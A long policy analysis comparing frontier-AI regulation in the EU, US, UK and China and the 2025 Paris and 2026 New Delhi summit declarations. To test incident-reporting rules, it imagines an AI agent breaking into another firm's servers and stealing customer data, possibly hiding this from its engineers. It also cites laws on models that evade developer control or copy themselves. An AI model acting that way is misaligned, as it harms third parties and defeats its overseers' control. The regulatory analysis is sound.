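Meta had already announced that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does add detail to the Act, which mentions neither compulsory outside evaluators nor a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks. The Commission says that the Code only helps companies meet existing duties and that Meta can meet them in another way. The AI Office will probably still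 use the Code to assess companies that rejected it, because the Office has no other detailed standard.

Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the Code's safety chapter, counting xAI. Whether a company had published the safety framework it promised at Seoul did not predict whether it would sign the Code. Meta published a framework but refused to sign. Mistral signed, although by METR's count it had not published a framework.

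### Chinese developers

China's government endorsed none of the Seoul texts, but three Chinese companies made the Seoul commitments. Zhipu did so in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI followed in February 2025. None of the three had published a safety framework by METR's count, and none is on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, have joined neither the Seoul commitments nor the Code.

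The AI Act still covers any models they offer in the EU. But without the Code, they have no agreed format for reporting to the AI Office, and the office has to learn about their testing by requesting information and running its own evaluations.

Chinese models can also reduce how many models American and European signatories have to protect under the Code. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models' parameters, and these releases can trigger the exemption even if the developer never signed the Code.

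Open release also weakens the AI Office's strongest power. The office could order a Chinese developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

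## How the US, UK and China regulate the same models

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion offers a general-purpose model in Europe and plans to launch it as a public chatbot in the US, Britain and China. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the AI Act's threshold. Suppose also that one of its agents, while working for the company's own engineers, later breaks into another firm's servers and copies customer data, but nobody is hurt.

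In the EU, the company would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, or $600 million, for breaking the rules. The US, the UK and China would ask for different things, and in some cases nothing.

### A voluntary check in Washington

No US federal law requires the company to test its model or show it to the government before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary procedure instead. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to measure models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

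The company could ask the government whether its model is likely to count. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It could also help choose those partners, who would use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. The government's access period would come before the partners get the model, but not necessarily before the public does.

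The procedure covers less than the AI Act does because it selects models only by their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not be covered.

The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that tests models by agreement with their developers and represents the US in the international network of institutes. The NSA's director makes the decision about each model. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, serves only as a channel for the other departments to consult the commerce secretary.

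The company would also have trouble finding out what the voluntary framework involves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives its deadline as 1 August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September.

The Trump administration's framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does restrict sharing, the EU's AI Office could demand access from an American developer whose own government had asked it to refuse.

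### Is the framework really voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the treasury secretary beforehand. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

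The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy because, without public criteria or court review, a president could favour one company over another or give a political ally early access.

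The two cases would give any company a strong reason to cooperate, though two cases in one month do not yet amount to a system, and both came before the White House had finalised the framework. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and courts would probably block an attempt. But export controls already exist in law, so the government can take a model off the market without requiring a permit. Our imagined company could legally refuse to share its model, but it would be taking a large commercial risk.

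Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company sends its safety report to the AI Office by the day of release and does not wait for approval. An AI executive quoted by The Next Web was therefore wrong to call the US arrangement "a de facto European-style licensing regime". For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government exercised more control over releases than the EU has ever claimed.

The best case for the federal approach is that it helps defenders and can be put in place quickly. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, giving it first to the people who maintain hospitals' and banks' systems lets them repair the flaws before criminals can use the same model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. The AI Act doesn't give defenders this head start. The administration issued the order and export controls in June, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April,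 which is faster than the EU can normally pass or change a law.

The order would not require the company to report anything after the break-in. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that provision is aimed at criminals and would probably not apply to an accident.

### What California requires

California imposes the first binding duties the company would face in the US. The California Legislature's *Senate Bil No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward that total. Its heavier duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

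The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines with numbers. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
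- evade the control of its developer or user

Before launch, the company must have published a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. At launch, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to use outside evaluators, and no state official tests the model or approves its release.

Much of this resembles the promises that companies made in Seoul, and developers still set their own thresholds. But a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework, which may tempt companies to write vague frameworks. California's legislators said they moved beyond promises because some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

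California's law, whose stated aim is transparency, is clearer than the EU's about internal use of models and more open about developers' frameworks. It covers a developer's internal use of its own models, while lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers models in testing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also publish the framework itself, with redactions they have to justify, whereas signatories of the EU's Code have to publish at most a summary.

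The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

### The break-in that California might not count

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The imagined break-in would probably not qualify. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (parameters) count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but it would be far greater than the damage from a breach of one firm's customer records.

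One category of incident must be reported even if no one is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company might therefore have to report the break-in if the agent had hidden it from the company's engineers, but might not if the agent had left an accurate record of the attack. In either case, the EU's Code asks for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

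The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. The fine alone would hardly deter such a company, though several violations could add up and a lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*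 (2026).

The amendments brought the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* close to California's law. A passage on legislative intent repeats California's almost word for word. A company that has prepared for one law has therefore done most of the preparation for the other.

The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws and finds that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also lets its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, write and enforce rules, so the details can change without a new law.

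New York also has a kind of registration. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure and payment of its share of the cost of oversight. The disclosure gives the regulator the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a missing or false one can cost $1,000 a day. This is much less than a licence, because the state does not examine the model as a condition of filing.

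### Federal law against state law

The company might not have to follow these state laws for long. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override, or "preempt", them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for one light national standard in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

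That order created a task force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that existing federal rules override parts of such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

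EPIC's argument is strong, since overriding state law is normally up to Congress. But a lawsuit can have an effect even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and those suits may have added to the pressure for the change.

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would most affect the laws of California and New York, and a bill similar to theirs that had passed in Illinois.

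In exchange, the draft would put much of those laws into federal law and add an audit requirement that neither California nor New York has. Every six months, a large developer would have to pay a licensed auditor to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. The auditor would see unredacted documents. CAISI would receive incident reports and could order extra audits, which would make it closer to a regulator. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

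Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would move the regulator's role to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and omits California's requirement that someone die or be injured. The imagined break-in would probably count under the federal bill, so a federal law may not always be the weaker one.

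The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules and concentrate oversight on the largest developers. State rules for frontier models still differ little, because New York deliberately copied California's. The differences could grow, however, and a company would rather have one deadline for reporting incidents than several.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it overrides so much state law. The sponsors have since moved closer to Bullock's position. The July bill blocks new state duties on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and called for a federal "floor", under which states could keep laws that give people stronger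 protection than the federal law. Someone would still have to decide which laws qualify. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of a floor, but a bill also needs the Senate and the president. Until one passes, developers have to follow the state laws.

### Britain: many regulators, none for the model itself

Britain has no law on frontier models, so a company could launch one there without showing it to anyone. Since a 2023 white paper, British governments have relied on existing regulators, which apply general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, Ofcom enforces online safety law, and other regulators cover finance, medical devices and competition.

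Data protection law requires the company to assess the risks before launch if the chatbot's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. For this company that is $800 million, more than the AI Act's highest fine for providers of general-purpose models. The Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, including ones that search the web, allows fines of up to 10%. But all of these rules address particular uses and harms, and no regulator is responsible for checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

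The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks companies for access to models before release, but it is not a regulator. Companies can refuse, and the institute cannot delay a launch because of what it finds. Companies were slow to grant access at first, but the institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, according to Thurnherr and colleagues.

Supporters of this approach can argue that companies share more with a body that cannot penalise them. The institute's staff may then find a problem while the developer can still fix it easily, whereas the AI Office may see the test results only on the day of release. This is an advantage if the aim is to understand new models early.

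The UK institute's access to models depends on companies' goodwill, and the developers most willing to open their models to outsiders are probably not the ones that worry governments most. US decisions could also limit that access. If the unpublished US framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments, the institute would have no legal right to demand access, while the EU's AI Office would have one for models on the EU market.

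After the break-in, the company would have no duty to tell UK AISI. The firm that lost the customer data would normally have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if the breach put people at risk. British officials might therefore learn about the theft well before they learned that an AI agent had done it.

The Labour Party promised to change this before it won the 2024 election, and that July the new government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill. It now wants governments to agree on international principles first, which it hopes to achieve through its proposed Manchester Compact.

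There is a case for Britain to wait for international agreement before legislating. Most leading developers are American, and Britain alone has less power over them than the EU, with its market of 27 countries. A British law that matched later international rules would also be easier for companies to follow. But the timetable now depends on other governments, some of which do not want binding rules. The EU legislated without waiting for an agreement, and it still takes part in the talks.

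### China: permission for public services

China is the only one of the three countries where the company would need officials to accept its chatbot before launch. China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied to services for the public in mainland China since August 2023. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most general chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

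The company tests the service itself or hires someone to test it. It then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials can ask the chatbot their own questions before the national office decides. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A business that builds an app on a registered model follows a shorter procedure.

In practice, mainly Chinese developers use this route. The best-known American chatbots do not officially operate in mainland China, and the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

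A national standard in force since November 2025 indicates what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, most of them involving political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

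China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, almost a year before the EU's transparency rules for deepfakes. Companies must attach visible or audible labels to AI-generated content in many settings and add hidden information about its origin to the files. Platforms must check for these marks and warn users about content that is probably synthetic.

The binding rules cover severe risks much less. An earlier version of the national standard, from 2024, warned providers about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about malware and biological and chemical weapons, but the numerical tests did not cover these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, covers them in more detail, including the misuse of knowledge about weapons and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. It recommends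 safeguards but creates no legal duties. The company could therefore register its chatbot without proving that it would not help someone make a pathogen.

The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The agent in the imagined break-in was working for the company's own engineers, so the Measures would probably not apply to it. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents give most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious one, but they are written for the operator whose network suffers the incident. The hacked firm would have to report if the damage was serious enough, and it is less clear that the AI company would have to.

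If a chatbot breaks China's rules on services offered to the public, the regulator can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the chatbot. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, though suspension is a greater threat to a large company.

Defenders of the Chinese approach can say that it stops an unacceptable service before anyone has used it. It also leaves research largely alone and lets regulators add rules for one problem at a time, as they did with labels. If the aim is to control what the public sees, this works better than anything in the US, Britain or the EU. But it also gives the state power over political speech, which is a large part of its purpose and a reason democracies could not simply copy it. Chinese regulators could add other tests to the existing pre-launch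 review, such as whether a model helps with weapons or can copy itself.

### The four approaches compared

None of the four systems legally requires a government to test a model for catastrophic risks before its release. China comes closest to requiring government tests before release, but its tests mostly cover content. The EU focuses more than the others on catastrophic risks, but leaves the first tests to companies and the evaluators they choose.

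| | US | UK | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Federal: nothing binding. California, and New York from January 2027: publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Nothing specific to frontier models; data protection and other general laws apply | Pass a security assessment and register the public service | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the Code, send a report to the AI Office by release |
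| **Who may test** | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | UK AISI, if the company agrees | The company or a hired tester, then the internet regulator | The company and, under the Code, usually outsiders; the AI Office can require access |
| **After an incident** | Federal: no specific duty. California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. New York: 72 hours | No duty to report to UK AISI; 72 hours for many personal data breaches | Usually four hours for a serious cybersecurity incident on the operator's network | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
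| **Highest penalty** | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $3 million for repeat violations. Federal export controls can also remove a model | None specific to frontier models; up to 4% of turnover under data protection law and 10% under online safety law | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan | 3% of turnover; withdrawal or recall of the model |

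## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

The EU, the US, the UK and China all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In February 2025, the EU and China signed the Paris statement, but the US and the UK refused. A year later, all four endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Over the same period, the summits' focus moved from the dangers of advanced AI towards investing in it and spreading its use.

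France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, it drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people. The agenda had also grown, and the Council of the European Union listed five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

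### What the governments signed in Paris

The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, with CSIS giving 61 countries and regional blocs and the Law Gazette giving 60 national governments plus the two unions. The Canadian list includes all 27 EU member states, compared with six at Bletchley, and they make up almost half of the countries that signed.

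The signatories of the Paris statement wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, improve AI's effects on jobs and limit its environmental costs. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study the job market. Some launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

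The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", the only risks they described as such, and to continue work on transparency. The statement contains none of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", CSIS reported.

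One sentence of the Paris statement changed after the EU's ministers had voted. In the version sent to EU delegations on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the governments had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the published text, they only take note of discussions in international forums. On a strict reading of *Council v Commission*, the ministers should have approved the new sentence as well, though it hardly affected the EU's interests.

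### Why Britain and the US refused

The British government told the press that it did not sign the statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated both reasons in a letter that July. The letter also said that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

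The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to identify what the British government disagreed with. But Britain was mostly objecting to what the statement left out, and it was right about the omissions. The Bletchley declaration covered cyberattacks and biotechnology, and the Paris statement mentioned neither. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit, which fits its stated reason for not signing.

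The US declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the US thought the statement did too much, and adding the security commitments Britain wanted would not have met its objections. Removing the passages the US disliked would have left even less of what Britain wanted.

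The Paris statement supports open models and help for developing countries, both of which China had backed at Bletchley, and gives the United Nations a role in AI governance. These points probably made it easy for China to sign.

### Vance's criticism of European regulation

US vice president JD Vance set out the new administration's approach on the second day. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI's development would unfairly favour the companies already leading the field.

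Vance criticised two EU laws by name. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, burdened American companies with rules on removing content and policing "so-called misinformation". He argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid them. He also said the US "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

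Vance's point about small firms has some force, because a fixed legal cost is a heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for one with ten thousand. It is much weaker as a criticism of the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, because those rules apply to few companies and most of them could afford a compliance team. Neither of the laws Vance criticised deals with dangerous capabilities in AI models.

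The warning about American companies probably mattered more to the EU than the arguments did, because the AI Office could start a dispute with Washington if it fined an American developer or recalled its model.

### The EU's reply and InvestAI

CSIS reported that Vance left before the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, began. Her speech had more in common with his than his departure suggests. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time to act. She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race to the US and China. She argued that Europe should concentrate on adoption, using its industrial data and expertise to apply AI in particular industries.

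Von der Leyen defended the AI Act partly on business grounds, saying that it gives 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones and that safety is in the interest of business. But she also promised to cut red tape. She did not mention the incident reporting or the international alerts she had proposed at Bletchley.

Her main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through a separate initiative, and the EU would "top up" this sum with €50 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion fund within the plan that would help build four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. They would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the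 "AI factories" the EU was already setting up around its public supercomputers. The EU would take on some of the risk through its budget to attract other investors.

InvestAI's €200 billion was a target for total investment, and three quarters of it depended on private pledges. The Commission's initial funding was to be redirected from existing EU programmes. A year later, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. InvestAI could give European start-ups and scientists much easier access to computing power, but it was too small to close the gap with American spending.

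Von der Leyen had also presented the gigafactories as a way to open up access when she met European leaders and company heads in Paris. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, she promised that computing power would not be "a monopoly of a few". She compared the project to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

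French President Emmanuel Macron went further than von der Leyen on regulation, saying that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that EU leaders had focused mainly on competition rather than safety. That is a fair description of the speeches, but work on the AI Act continued. The schedule in the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend Artificial* (2025) listed Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, for a panel on the unfinished Code of Practice and a workshop on AI factories.

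### All four sign in New Delhi

India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026 and admitted 300,000 people. It was the first summit in the series to take place in a developing country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) said they came from 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a list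 from between those dates, with 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. It identifies the two organisations as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

The US, Britain, China and all 27 EU member states are on that list, as are Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. China endorsed the declaration although its delegation was small. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

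The American signature was more surprising. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Vance had asked for international rules that would help the technology grow, but Kratsios argued that AI governance had to be local and advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. Brookings suggests that the US could endorse the declaration because its commitments were voluntary and non-binding.

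Kratsios also announced US financing for developing countries that buy American AI, and a scheme to send technical volunteers to help them use it. On the same day, the US and India signed a separate declaration in which they promised an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported.

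### What the EU announced in India

Virkkunen endorsed the declaration for the EU. The European Commission said the endorsement reaffirmed its commitment to its partnership with India and to stronger global AI governance, though the declaration does not mention governance.

The Commission's other announcements were about talent and technology. Virkkunen and the Indian foreign minister launched a European Legal Gateway Office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers. Virkkunen also launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European models. The Commission invited healthcare organisations to join a network of centres that use AI to screen for cancer and heart disease, and asked experts to join a forum to map work on frontier AI in the EU.

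Agence Europe's *At AI Summit in New Delhi, EU looks for path to sovereignty* presented the announcements as a search for technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign suppliers. For the EU, sovereignty meant building its own large models, while the US used the word in New Delhi to recommend buying American technology and running it locally.

### The three texts compared

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
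|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe risks** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | None; the only risk named is to information integrity | None |
| **Testing** | Developers should test frontier models; governments should improve evaluation | Nothing on frontier models; the public-interest platform can support audit projects | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
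| **Institutions** | A network of research on frontier AI safety | A public-interest platform, observatories on energy and jobs, and the UN dialogue and panel | Voluntary platforms for science, trusted AI and sharing useful applications |
| **Stated duties** | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility"; governments will build risk-based policies | Governments will continue work on information risks and transparency, and start the UN dialogue | None for developers; governments mostly "take note" of initiatives |

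The Bletchley signatories at least assigned a responsibility to developers and set an agenda for governments. In New Delhi, the governments recognised the importance of security and supported "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". Their declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention "risk" or "safety".

The published declaration differs from the draft that EU member states received on 13 February only in small corrections to the English. Any negotiation over safety had therefore ended at least three days before the summit opened, so the EU did not lose stronger wording at the last minute.

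### Did weaker wording bring more signatures?

The number of countries endorsing the declarations rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 89 in New Delhi, while severe risks disappeared from the texts. Governments may have agreed more widely because they were agreeing to less. Amba Kak, co-lead of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a version of this argument after New Delhi, telling reporters that the wide endorsement, "especially from the US", pointed to an agenda approved by the AI industry rather than one that protected the public.

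The signatory totals are poor evidence that weaker wording attracts more governments. Britain invited about 30 countries to Bletchley, so most of the governments that signed in New Delhi had no chance to sign the first declaration on the day. A stronger text in New Delhi might have attracted fewer of them, but nobody asked them to sign one. Some Paris signatories, including Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission, are missing from the New Delhi list, although the New Delhi declaration had weaker wording and dealt with access for developing countries.

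The EU, the US, the UK and China all signed the Bletchley declaration, which had the strongest warnings about catastrophic harm. The US and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement, which omitted those warnings. Removing the warnings was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the four to agree. The change of US president between the two summits probably mattered more than the wording on safety.

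The argument does hold up well for the American return, though. The Paris signatories endorsed a UN dialogue and referred to human rights, gender equality and sustainable development. The New Delhi declaration omits the UN dialogue, human rights and gender equality. It promises respect for "national sovereignty", and its environmental passage is mainly about efficient systems. These changes closely match the objections the US reportedly had in Paris. But they mostly removed language on social goals and international governance, since the commitments on testing were already gone.

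Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its objections to the Paris statement applied even more to the New Delhi declaration, which contains less about global governance and nothing specific about national security. Britain may have been willing to accept vagueness in a text about access but not in one about governance. It may also have found it easier to refuse to sign alongside the US than alone. The official reasons it gave in 2025 do not show which explanation is right.

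### The case for a wider agenda

The summits arguably had to change their subject once more countries took part. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so they would have had only a minor role in a summit limited to catastrophic risk. A minister in Senegal or Nepal has little say over how an American company tests a model, but has to decide whether schools and hospitals should use it and how to pay for the computing power. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread wish to benefit from AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs.

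Work on access can also make AI safer. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes a separate voluntary commitment, made in New Delhi, to build data sets and benchmarks for under-represented languages. The international network's second joint test found that models' safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, so better tests in under-represented languages would help find dangerous failures as well as poor translations.

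Kratsios overstated the argument when he said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. Rules for the most capable models apply to a small number of rich companies, and nothing in them stops a developing country from using AI. The Bletchley signatories had combined warnings about catastrophic harm with support for developing countries, so governments did not have to choose between the two.

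The declaration also does little to widen access to AI. It commits no money, sets no targets and provides no computing power, such as chips, to countries that lack it. Governments only "take note" of a charter on spreading AI more widely. Fortune (2026) reported that the summit week was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and that some people who had hoped for a real change in global governance left with mixed feelings.

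The meetings still addressed safety. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and a panel discussed a second version of the OECD's reporting scheme for AI developers. After Paris, however, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and preferred to concentrate on existing forums, including those at the United Nations. The summits have continued, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

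### How far the EU moved

The EU's speeches and announcements changed focus as the summits did. Von der Leyen's proposals at Bletchley were meant to prevent harm, while her main proposal in Paris was to raise money. The Commission's announcements in New Delhi covered skills, health and European models, but not testing or incident reporting. The EU also endorsed two texts that are less demanding of developers than the one it signed in 2023.

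The EU's AI law changed much less. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule between the two summits. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. That delay fits von der Leyen's promise to cut red tape, although her speech does not prove that the summit caused it. By late 2026, the AI Act required far more of frontier developers than the EU had asked other governments to support in New Delhi.

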